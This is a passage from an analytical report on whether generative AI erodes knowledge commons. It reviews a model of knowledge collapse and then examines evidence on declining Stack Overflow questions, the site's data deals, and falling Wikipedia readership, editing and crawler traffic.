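In both forum models, AI mainly competes with the forum for users. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts instead from a person's own effort to learn. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. The doctor does this work for the patient, and the contribution to general knowledge is a by-product that mostly benefits others.

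In the model, people put in less effort when an AI agent gives them good advice about their particular case, so they produce less general knowledge as a by-product. General knowledge goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. Advice about a case is useless without general knowledge, so effort becomes even less rewarding as that knowledge shrinks. Better AI can therefore leave everyone worse off later, even though it helps each person now.

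Whether knowledge can disappear altogether depends on how strongly people cut their effort when it pays less. Economists measure this by an elasticity, and the critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10 per cent fall in the payoff reduces effort by about a third. The number comes from what happens when little knowledge is left:

- Reducing the stock of knowledge to a quarter halves the payoff from effort.
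- A quarter of the stock needs only a sixteenth of the effort to maintain.
- With an elasticity of 4, halving the payoff cuts effort to a sixteenth (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), exactly what is needed.

If the elasticity is above 4, society has a tipping point. Knowledge stays at a good level if there is enough of it to begin with, but below that amount people do too little to maintain it and it declines towards zero. More accurate AI raises the amount needed, and beyond a certain accuracy knowledge collapses from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, there is no tipping point, but general knowledge still falls as AI becomes more accurate, and beyond some level of accuracy the loss outweighs the benefit of better advice.

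*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, stresses that collapse is conditional and that professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties can sustain effort. The mathematics strongly supports this. A small stock of knowledge needs very little upkeep, so a few people who would learn regardless of the payoff are enough to keep it from vanishing, though it may stay small. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has identical people in every generation and no overlap between old and young, and argues that including the older generation would change the model's stability results. Experienced members who teach newcomers on a forum or software project play a role similar to that older generation's.

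Another crucial assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where AI generates useful data without human effort. As long as such data can't fully replace what people learn, the same forces remain, but some knowledge survives even in the worst outcome. If AI could fully replace human discovery, the argument for collapse would fail. AI systems now produce new mathematical results, so the argument is already weaker in mathematics than in fields where knowledge comes from treating patients or running machines.

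Acemoglu and colleagues use Stack Overflow as an example. A software engineer who fixes a rare fault gains a working system, but posting a clear account of the fix would help many others and bring the engineer little. In their equations, effort adds to public knowledge automatically, whereas a real engineer must also decide to write the account and post it. The model therefore shows how people might stop learning things worth sharing, but it leaves out the decision to share, which is where copyleft and resentment of AI companies would matter.

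The MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, describes a two-stage policy in its plain-language summary. A temporary moratorium on AI agents would let knowledge recover above the tipping point, and a permanent cap would then hold their accuracy at the best level. The moratorium makes sense only where effort is elastic enough for a tipping point to exist. Acemoglu and colleagues expect effort to be less elastic in fields such as medicine, where professional standards require years of training.

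They found that wider sharing is a gentler remedy. The more people pool what they learn, the more accurate AI can become before knowledge collapses. In very large communities, the accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. Licences could affect this if contributors responded to AI training by closing their code or moving it behind a paywall. Fewer people would then pool their knowledge, and the community would be less able to withstand the loss of effort.

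### Adding training to the models

*Market Design for AI* (2026) gives training a larger role. In its model, an AI company trains freely on people's work and sells output that largely replaces it, which weakens their incentive to produce good work. Because the company prefers to train on typical material, the incentives of original creators fall further below the socially optimal level than those of creators who follow trends. Training matters in this model because it lets the company make a competing product. The loss would be the same if the law allowed the copying, and smaller if the AI's output did not compete with the originals.

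Creators can also refuse to share their work with AI. According to *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) modelled creators who choose both the quality of their work and whether to share it with a platform's AI. The Unsplash photographers who moved to the paid service made a similar choice. Developers who publish code for anyone to read can't easily withhold it only from AI companies.

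The model of Koren and colleagues does not include a grievance about AI training, but one can easily be added as an extra cost of sharing. If maintainers dislike AI companies' use of their code so much that sharing a package feels $1,000 a year more costly, the cost rises from $5,000 to $6,000 and the number of shared packages falls from 100 to 83. If there is no grievance but 65 per cent of users switch to agents, the number falls to 35. To reduce sharing as much, the grievance would have to feel like an extra cost of about $9,500 a year, nearly twice the actual cost of sharing.

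If both happen, about 29 packages remain. The grievance would remove 17 packages on its own, but it removes only six more after AI use has removed 65. These numbers are invented, and a maintainer who chose the GPL on principle might feel a much larger loss. But in a model like this, even a real training effect would be hard to see in total contributions once most users had switched to AI.

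## Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

People have switched to AI from Stack Overflow more than from any other commons. AI companies trained on the site's questions and answers, which carry a share-alike licence, and the company that runs the site now sells them access to these posts. The site also publishes dated records of what its users post, which are a good place to look for evidence that people leave a commons because companies train on it.

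### Questions per month

Programmers asked 207,204 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month. Annual totals stayed above two million until 2017 and then declined, apart from a small rise in the pandemic year of 2020. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, took these totals from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database:

| Year | New questions | Average per month |
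|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,000 |

Stack Overflow received 109,120 new questions in November 2022, and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 for December 2025, 78 per cent fewer than a year earlier. PPC Land counted 1,442 in July 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, found 969 in September and 808 in the first 24 days of October, a pace of about 1,000 for the full month.

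In early January, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly number at about 300, which was far too low. January ended with 2,910 questions, or about 94 a day, so the 300 was probably the count for the first few days of the month.

Charts that circulated in 2023 seemed to show that the site had lost 35 or even 50 per cent of its traffic. Stack Overflow (2023) explained that it had changed the settings of the cookie Google's software uses to count visitors, so the software missed some of them. The company put the real fall in visits at about 5 per cent compared with 2022, and 14 per cent in April 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The number of new questions fell much further, by 41 per cent over the whole of 2023, because people can keep reading an archive after they stop adding to it.

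The question counts are also flawed because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. Older months have had more time to lose questions, so the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper. Counts for the same month also vary with the date of the search. PPC Land counted 3,314 questions for December 2025, while Cornelißen counted 4,166. Deletions can only lower a count, so something else must be changing the numbers too, perhaps moderators restoring questions.

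These revisions are tiny compared with the long decline, but they make comparisons between single months unreliable. PPC Land found that questions rose by 34 per cent between June and July 2026, while Cornelißen's later count showed a fall of 31 per cent.

### Measuring ChatGPT's effect

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT, so researchers had to separate any effect of ChatGPT from the earlier decline. In the best-known early attempt, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT was harder to use or less helpful.

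Two of the four sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, served programmers. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, though people there could reach it with software that hides their location. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, were forums for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time.

The researchers used difference-in-differences on the logarithm of weekly posts, counting both questions and answers:

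log(posts) = the site's usual level + whatever affected every site that week + β

The term β applies only to Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. The model compares percentage changes, as did the regression in which the Unsplash study's large effect disappeared, but the fall on Stack Overflow remained.

The estimate of β was −0.163, so posts over the six months were on average about 15 per cent (1 − *e*^−0.163) lower than the comparison implied. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 per cent and only marginally significant, so answers must have fallen more than questions.

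Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard the 25 per cent as a lower bound, for three reasons:

- ChatGPT probably took some posts from the comparison sites as well, which makes Stack Overflow's loss look smaller.
- Some of the remaining posts may have come from ChatGPT, although Stack Overflow banned such posts within a week of its release.
- The decline went on after the study period. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 in May 2022 to 30,000 in May 2024.

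They did not extend the comparison beyond May 2023, because newer models could do mathematics and were available in Russia and China. Their estimate is a lower bound only if nothing else hurt Stack Overflow in those months. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites does not remove the effect of problems specific to Stack Overflow.

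A problem with Stack Overflow itself would not as easily explain why some programming languages lost more posts than others. Among 69 languages, those with more projects on GitHub tended to lose more posts (a correlation of −0.45), and Python and JavaScript were among the hardest hit. This is what would happen if people were asking ChatGPT instead, since it was trained on far more code in popular languages and could answer questions about them better. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, stayed flat or rose slightly.

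The loss would matter less if ChatGPT had replaced only poor questions. To test whether it had, the researchers classed posts as good, neutral or bad by the votes they received in their first five weeks, and found that the proportions barely changed. Votes are a rough measure of quality, because a question can collect them even if it is too simple to teach anyone much.

The fall in posting varied somewhat with experience, although Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report similar falls among more and less experienced users. People posting for the first time posted about 8 per cent less than the comparison implied, people with one to 100 earlier posts about 22 per cent less, and those with more than 100 about 15 per cent less. The most experienced users cut their answers more than their questions, a year before Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering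 brought these users less visibility because fewer developers were using the site. These users may also have answered less because there were fewer questions to answer.

Another study, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that the number of questions fell by 14 per cent on average and by 28 per cent by May 2023. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, the study made its comparison within Stack Overflow, so a problem that affected the whole site equally should not distort the result. An earlier version reported a fall of only 2.6 per cent, so the size of these estimates depends a good deal on method.

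### Why Reddit did not follow

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with Reddit's developer communities between October 2021 and March 2023. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about a fifth within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release, while the Reddit communities did not decline. Burtch and colleagues think people go to Reddit partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot provides less easily than correct answers. They also found a sharp fall among new users of Stack Overflow, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found only a small one, and the disagreement seems unresolved.

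Ibrahim and Zaki tested the contrast more thoroughly by comparing 26 Reddit communities for practical advice, such as legal, medical or technical help, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting, which AI can't easily replace. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones, and the margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4 per cent. Their checks with AI-text detection software suggest that machine-written posts were not hiding a large drop in posts by people.

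They then reran the analysis at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed. Some of these runs produced effects as large as the published ones. For example, communities where people ask questions out of curiosity had been shrinking relative to hobby communities for years before ChatGPT's release. Their 18 per cent relative decline after the release, which looks like substitution, continued that trend at about the same rate.

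AI companies train on Reddit's posts too, and Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024. If knowing about training were enough to make people stop posting, Reddit's advice communities should have lost posts as well. But they are a weak test of whether training on copyleft work discourages contributions, because nobody had promised Reddit's users that adaptations of their posts would stay free.

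### Harder questions, and far fewer of them

Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if it combined subject tags that had never appeared together before. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, they found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent after ChatGPT's release, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9 per cent of the total, the highest share since at least 2020. Sharma concluded that people still have a role in problems that nobody has solved yet.

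The extra novel questions replaced only about one in six of the lost ones, and the gain did not last. The whole site received 969 questions in September 2026, fewer than the earlier monthly gain in novel questions. An unusual combination of tags also doesn't necessarily mean a question is hard, since the asker may just be using two common tools together.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, measured difficulty more directly and tracked it for three years. They checked an AI model against questions that four people had classified identically, then used it to sort 54,600 Python questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. Basic questions fell from about 33 to 7 per cent of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The fall in basic questions was mostly in topics that Stack Overflow had covered heavily before ChatGPT,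 where models had the most training material.

Han and colleagues conclude that complex and uncommon knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If the shares for Python held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 (15 per cent of 109,120) to about 2,200 in December 2025 (54 per cent of 4,166). Hard questions have declined proportionally less than easy ones, but most of them have gone too. By the end of the study, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80 per cent below the level implied by the earlier trend.

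The company's own surveys are consistent with this. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. In the company's 2026 survey, which had 30,903 responses, 64 per cent said they visited the site less often for simple questions.

A senior executive cited that figure in October 2026 in reply to predictions of the site's death. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces the reply, in which the executive also said that developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. Checking may well be common, since it would not show up in the question count. The claim about advanced questions is harder to reconcile with a total of about a thousand questions a month, unless it means that the remaining users ask more advanced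 ones.

### The moderation explanation

Many programmers blame the site's decline on its strictness. Volunteer moderators and experienced users close questions that they consider duplicates, unclear or off-topic, and newcomers often find this hostile. In *Stack overflow is almost dead*, The Pragmatic Engineer recalls that questions began to be closed faster and in larger numbers, and that the site came to feel unwelcoming. It dates the faster decline to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which were closed, got no response or were downvoted without explanation.

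Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell from 207,000 in March 2014 to 109,000 in November 2022, and the site's strictness may well explain much of that decline before ChatGPT's release. Strictness could explain the later decline only if it had become much worse in the weeks when ChatGPT appeared, and mainly for easy questions about popular languages. Projecting the earlier decline forward gives a rough idea of how much strictness leaves unexplained. Between 2020 and 2022, the annual number of questions fell by about 259,000 each year. If it had kept falling by that amount, the site would have received about 558,000 questions in 2025. If it had kept falling by the same percentage, the site would have received about 817,000. It received 108,981. This projection probably exaggerates the earlier decline, because the pandemic had raised the 2020 total.

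The two explanations can also work together. People who put up with rude treatment because they had no other source of answers could leave once a chatbot offered answers without the rudeness. That would still be substitution, but a friendlier forum might have lost fewer people. The contrast with Reddit fits this idea, although Reddit differs from Stack Overflow in many other ways. The mathematics forums belong to Stack Overflow's network and use the same system of votes and reputation, so that system alone cannot have caused the gap that opened after ChatGPT's release.

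### Selling the answers

Stack Overflow sells AI companies continuous access to its users' public questions and answers through a subscription service called OverflowAPI, so that they can train models on them. Google and OpenAI both signed up, and the company announced the OpenAI deal in May 2024. It said that customers must commit to crediting contributors. The share-alike licence already lets anyone copy the text, so the company is mainly selling convenient and up-to-date access, which is worth less when few people add anything new.

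Some users responded to the OpenAI deal by deleting their answers or replacing them with gibberish. Moderators restored the text, and the site suspended some of the accounts. Other users changed their display names to messages saying that they no longer fed AI. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gain, community strain*, found a spike in the number of edits that moderators reversed around the time of the announcement. They also studied how users reacted to four of the company's posts about AI between April 2023 and July 2025:

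| Company post | Views | Upvotes minus downvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer survey of 2025 | 13,306 | −131 |
| Use of ChatGPT on the site | 23,820 | −216 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 |
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 |

The two deals to supply data drew the worst scores. Scholtz and colleagues then read 81 replies by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, who make up about 9 per cent of active users. Reactions were 98 per cent negative on credit for contributors and 99 per cent negative on payment. One user complained, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free". Some users said that AI companies ignored the share-alike licence or that nobody could enforce it against them, which is the central complaint in the argument about copyleft.

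This is good evidence that some committed contributors felt cheated, but it doesn't show how many stopped contributing as a result. People who read and vote on company announcements are unusual, and the angriest have the most reason to reply. Scholtz and colleagues say their method cannot support causal conclusions about the whole site. They also describe a strike by moderators from June to August 2023, but the moderators were protesting the company's decision to allow AI-generated posts. The strike is evidence about the burden of low-quality AI submissions, not about training.

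Nobody appears to have measured how many answers the protesters removed or how much less they wrote afterwards. The number of questions fell by 49 per cent in 2024 and by 73 per cent in 2025, so the decline sped up after the OpenAI deal. But AI tools were improving and spreading over the same period, and the annual totals can't separate their effect from the deal's. Most of the studies described above use data that end in 2023. Han and colleagues' data run to November 2025, but they tested for a change only at ChatGPT's release, not at the time of the deal.

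The number of questions is also the wrong measure, because the people with the most reason to resent training are those who write answers. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were leaving disproportionately, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) attributes this to experts feeling that their effort goes unrewarded. They could feel that way because they resent AI companies, have fewer readers or have fewer interesting questions to answer.

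The strongest evidence that people substituted ChatGPT for Stack Overflow can't show whether AI training on users' answers also drove people away. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful, including its Russian-language counterpart and two mathematics forums. Those three sites belong to the Stack Exchange network, so their text carries the same share-alike licence as Stack Overflow's, and AI companies could train on it just as freely. If resentment of training had reduced posting equally on all these sites, the comparison would have subtracted that decline. The extra decline on Stack Overflow, where ChatGPT was available and useful, is strong evidence that people asked ChatGPT instead of posting on the site.

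The public records would allow a better test. Researchers could count how many answers established answerers wrote for each new question in their subjects, before and after the OpenAI announcement in May 2024. If AI training discouraged them from contributing, that ratio should drop suddenly after the announcement, and drop most among people with the most answers on the site. A steady fall in questions would not by itself cause such a drop.

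## Wikipedia's readers and editors since 2022

Chatbots compete with both Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. Asking a question on Stack Overflow is itself a contribution, so the site loses something each time a person asks a chatbot instead. But hardly anyone who looks up a date of birth on Wikipedia was going to edit the article. Wikipedia could therefore lose many readers before it lost any editors, so readers and editors need to be counted separately.

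### How many readers have gone

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. Readership had seemed to be holding up until the Foundation looked into a jump in traffic from Brazil in May 2025. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the visitors turned out to be bots posing as people. The Foundation revised its detection rules, recounted, and found the decline. It blamed chatbots and search summaries that answer from Wikipedia's articles without people visiting the site, and the growing habit of looking things up on social video sites.

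The 8 per cent fall may be slightly too high. The Foundation's chart shows revised counts only from April 2025, so the comparison uses a stricter count for 2025 than for 2024. Any disguised bots in the 2024 figures would make that year's readership look larger than it was. However, bots that still escape detection hide part of a real fall.

Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, put visits to Wikipedia at 165 million a day in March 2022 and 128 million in March 2025, a fall of 22 or 23 per cent. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026) cites this estimate alongside the Wikimedia Foundation's own statistics, in which page views fell by only about 3 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Henner once chaired the Foundation's board, and the essay ran in the Signpost, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors.

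One figure counts visits and the other counts page views, and one visit can include several views. If people who wanted a single fact have moved to chatbots while others still read at length, visits will fall much faster than views. The Foundation counts requests that reach its own servers, including those from bots it mistakes for people, whereas Similarweb estimates traffic from samples. Similarweb's figure also compares two single months, and March 2022 was unusual because Russia had just invaded Ukraine. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) show in *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center article with the same title as Henner's essay, that the English article on the invasion drew 14.4 million views that month. The most-read article of March 2025 drew 6.1 million.

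### A shift of generations

Henner doubts that AI is the main cause, calling it "an accelerant, not the fire". The essay argues that younger people relate to knowledge differently, because they scroll and watch where older people searched and read. Its figures for page views across the Foundation's projects, with 2016 set at 100, give this some support:

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
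|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views (2016 = 100) | 100 | 103 | 99 | 94 | 98 | 97 | 91 |

Views fell by nine points between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and then rose in its first full year. Some of the early fall came from the end of the pandemic, because people had read more while they were at home. The six-point drop in 2025 fits the Foundation's explanation better, since Google was showing AI summaries in more than 100 countries by early that year. The essay's figures don't divide readers by age, so the generational shift remains an interpretation.

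Henner also compares the decline with the 83 per cent growth in the world's internet users since 2016. One reader replied that this is a poor measure of Wikipedia's standing where people can use it, because many new users live in places that Wikipedia serves badly or that block it, such as China. Other readers were annoyed that Henner had used Claude to help write the essay.

By April 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation no longer expected the readers to come back, and in its draft annual plan that month it called the change structural (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). Nearly 90 per cent of Wikipedia's visitors had historically arrived through Google.

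### What Google's summaries took away

The best causal evidence on readership concerns visits from search engines. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to compare search-engine visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German. Americans account for about 40 per cent of the English edition's traffic, while most readers of the German edition were in countries without the summaries.

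They compared percentage changes with a Poisson regression, and their averages are enough to reproduce the result by hand:

| Search visits per article per month | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4,222 | 624 |
| May to December 2024 | 3,559 | 557 |
| Later figure as a share of earlier | 84.3% | 89.2% |

Visits to the English and German editions both fell, perhaps partly because the later period includes the summer. The English edition kept 84.3 per cent of its visits and the German edition 89.2 per cent, a ratio of 94.5 per cent. The summaries therefore reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5.5 per cent. Comparing English with French instead gives a reduction of 4.8 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

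That average includes readers who never saw a summary. If Americans had accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search would have dropped by about 13 per cent, though the true drop is probably smaller because Google extended the feature to other countries during 2024.

When the researchers reran their analysis as if the summaries had launched in March 2024, they found no significant effect, which is reassuring. Another check was less reassuring, because the English and German series had not moved in perfect step before the actual launch. If they had drifted apart afterwards, for unrelated reasons, by more than about 40 per cent of the largest earlier gap, the data could no longer rule out an effect of zero. Google disputes the study's measure of referrals, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

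Reddit's ordinary communities gained commenters after the same change in search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that the summaries made Reddit more visible, because they often cite it and it seldom ranks near the top of ordinary results. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had less visibility to gain.

### Articles and languages that ChatGPT reached

Studies of ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia have found smaller effects than studies of Stack Overflow did. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, followed twelve language editions from 2021 to the start of 2024. Six, including English and Arabic, were in languages whose speakers mostly had access to ChatGPT. The other six, including Farsi and Vietnamese, were in languages of countries where it was banned or unavailable.

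Page views rose after ChatGPT's release in five editions of each group, but generally by less where people could use ChatGPT. English views rose by about 8 per cent and Arabic by 18 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for Vietnamese and 30 per cent for Farsi. This pattern is consistent with ChatGPT having slowed Wikipedia's growth, but also with many other explanations, because the researchers estimated each language separately and could not account for national events. They found no consistent change in editing. The number of edits did not change significantly in eight of the twelve languages, including English, while it rose in two and fell in two.

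Comparing articles within one language avoids the problem of national events. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) took popular English articles created since 2020 and asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to write an encyclopaedia article under each title. They scored how closely the two texts matched in meaning, then compared the half that matched best with the half that matched worst. In their first six months, the articles that matched best received about 29,000 fewer views a month than the comparison with the other half implied. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the effect on edits was close to zero for articles more than ten months old.

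The gap opened because activity rose on the hard-to-imitate articles and barely changed on the others. Another difficulty is that GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. Every article in the six-month comparison was new, so those measured after ChatGPT's release were all written well after that date. Some covered older subjects, but for a film or an election of 2023, a close match probably means that the model could predict the article's general shape from its title. That would be little use to a reader who wanted to know what happened.

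### New accounts, edits and editors

The Foundation's statistics, as Henner gives them, show a sharp fall in new accounts. The number of edits was 37 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2016, but it has hardly changed since 2021:

| Monthly average | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 317,000 | 286,000 | 202,000 |
| Edits by people with accounts | 15.6 million | 21.6 million | 21.4 million |

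New accounts fell by about 2 per cent a year between 2016 and 2021 and by about 8 per cent a year after that. The pandemic probably exaggerates the contrast, since it brought a wave of registrations that may have lifted the 2021 figure. Many people who register never edit, so the decline in editors could be smaller than the decline in new accounts.

Counts of active editors depend heavily on who is included. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that about 273,000 people edit a Wikipedia each month, while Seets and colleagues cite more than 600,000 active users from Wikipedia's statistics page. Neither figure shows how the number of editors has changed over time.

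In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined edits to English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. They calculate that the monthly number of people editing articles has fallen by 69 per cent from its peak and the number of edits by 55 per cent. The decline began around 2007, and the busiest 1 per cent of editors now do a larger share of the work. The total in Henner's table, which has barely changed since 2021, covers more than English Wikipedia. One reader asked whether it included Wikidata, a database where software lets one person make thousands of small edits. If it does, the total is a poor measure of how much people are writing.

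Reeves and colleagues also looked for a break in the trend when ChatGPT appeared. Relative to article edits, edits to policy pages immediately dropped by 22 per cent and edits to their attached discussions by 25 per cent, but the long-term trends did not change. Because they used article edits as the baseline, they would have missed any decline that affected articles and discussions equally.

AI can also keep up the volume of writing when there are few writers. A member of the Korean Wikipedia community built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, found that only 55 people used it in its first ten months, most of them experienced editors. They used it to produce 11.1 per cent of new articles and 27 per cent of the text added to the site. Drafts arrived faster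 than others could check them, so the community organised extra reviewing and then limited the tool's use. English Wikipedia went further and barred text written by language models in March 2026.

None of these researchers tested whether AI training itself drives editors away. Wikipedia has had no single event like Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI, which divided users from the company running their site. A mass walkout over training would probably have visibly reduced the number of edits, and there has been no such drop. But a slow loss of a few thousand editors who care most about the licence would not show up in totals this large.

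### The paradox of reuse

Wikipedia's licence lets others reuse its text, which serves its purpose of spreading knowledge. But people become editors and donors on Wikipedia's own pages, where they notice a mistake and click "edit" or see an appeal for money. Wikipedians use the term "paradox of reuse" for the idea that the more widely others reuse the articles, the fewer people visit those pages. If this holds, Wikipedia could run short of editors even if everyone consults it through chatbots. The Wikimedia Foundation warned in October 2025 that with fewer visits "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

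The Wikimedia Foundation has put rough numbers on the path from reuse to editing:

| Group | People | Share of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Use Wikipedia's content somewhere | 5 billion | |
| Read it on Wikipedia each month | 1.5 billion | 100% |
| Donate | 7.7 million | 0.51% |
| Edit each month | 273,000 | 0.02% |

Wikipedia has about one editor for every 5,500 readers. If that ratio stayed the same, an 8 per cent fall in readers would eventually lead Wikipedia to lose about 22,000 of its monthly editors. But the ratio would probably change, because people who want a single fact are the most likely to switch to a chatbot and the least likely to start editing, so Wikipedia might lose very few editors when they leave.

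The figures for new accounts allow a rough check. Page views fell by about 8 per cent between 2021 and 2025. If new accounts had fallen by the same proportion, about 264,000 people a month would have registered in 2025, but only 202,000 did. The fall in page views can therefore explain about a quarter of the lost registrations. If the fall in visits measured by Similarweb is a better measure of lost readers, it can explain about three quarters. So the apparent strength of the paradox depends on how readers should be counted, which is unsettled.

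The rest of the fall must come from readers becoming less likely to register. Phones are one plausible reason. Editing on a small screen is awkward, and mobile devices' share of English Wikipedia's traffic rose from 68 to 74 per cent over the same years, a shift that would have happened without AI.

So far, the data don't show that the loss of readers has led to less editing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the lost visits but not later editing, and Lyu and colleagues found a clear effect on views and at most a faint one on edits. The strongest evidence that losing readers reduces editing is still the Chinese government's 2005 block of Wikipedia, but that block removed fellow editors along with readers. Lyu and colleagues point out that contributors may react more slowly than readers, so the effect could still appear.

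The Wikimedia Foundation is acting as though the incentive to contribute will weaken. It plans to show editors how often sites such as Google and TikTok link to their pages, which might make up for some of the audience they can no longer see. Its targets, which The Signpost (2026) published in May, include more constructive edits by newcomers on mobile devices. It also wants donors to open accounts, hoping they will feel more attached to the site and give more.

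### Crawlers and paying customers

Seets and colleagues put bot page views on Wikipedia at more than 88 billion in 2025, about half the 177 billion human views that Henner gives for all the Wikimedia Foundation's projects. The bots include search engines' crawlers as well as those of AI companies. AI companies refer few visitors relative to the number of pages they crawl. Henner cites figures from Cloudflare, a firm that handles traffic for many websites, showing that Anthropic's crawlers fetched nearly 50,000 pages for every visitor the company referred. The ratio was 887 to one for OpenAI and 118 to one for Perplexity, an AI search company. These figures cover websites in general, not Wikipedia alone.

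Crawlers cost Wikipedia money for servers and staff time, and can do so even if no readers or editors leave. They also make it harder to tell whether readers are leaving, because the Wikimedia Foundation must keep improving its detection as bots get better at imitating people. According to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026), the Foundation now slows access for certain scrapers and charges companies such as Google and Meta.

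The Wikimedia Foundation charges heavy users through Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that began in 2021. The articles stay free under the share-alike licence, and customers pay for fast, reliable and convenient delivery. This gives heavy users a reason to stop scraping and a way to share the cost. In the financial year 2023–24, Enterprise brought in $3.4 million, or 1.8 per cent of the Foundation's income, up from $3.2 million the year before. A 2 per cent fall in the Foundation's other income would have more than offset this revenue. Enterprise revenue may have grown since then, as the Foundation plans to use it to depend less on donations.

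Even a much larger sum would address only part of the problem. Enterprise revenue can replace donations that Wikipedia loses when readers stop visiting, and the Foundation could spend it on better editing tools or on recruiting volunteers. But the payments do not bring editors an audience, and they do not settle the complaint about copyleft, because customers pay for delivery of the content and take on no new duty to share the models they train.

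## Open source projects since AI coding tools

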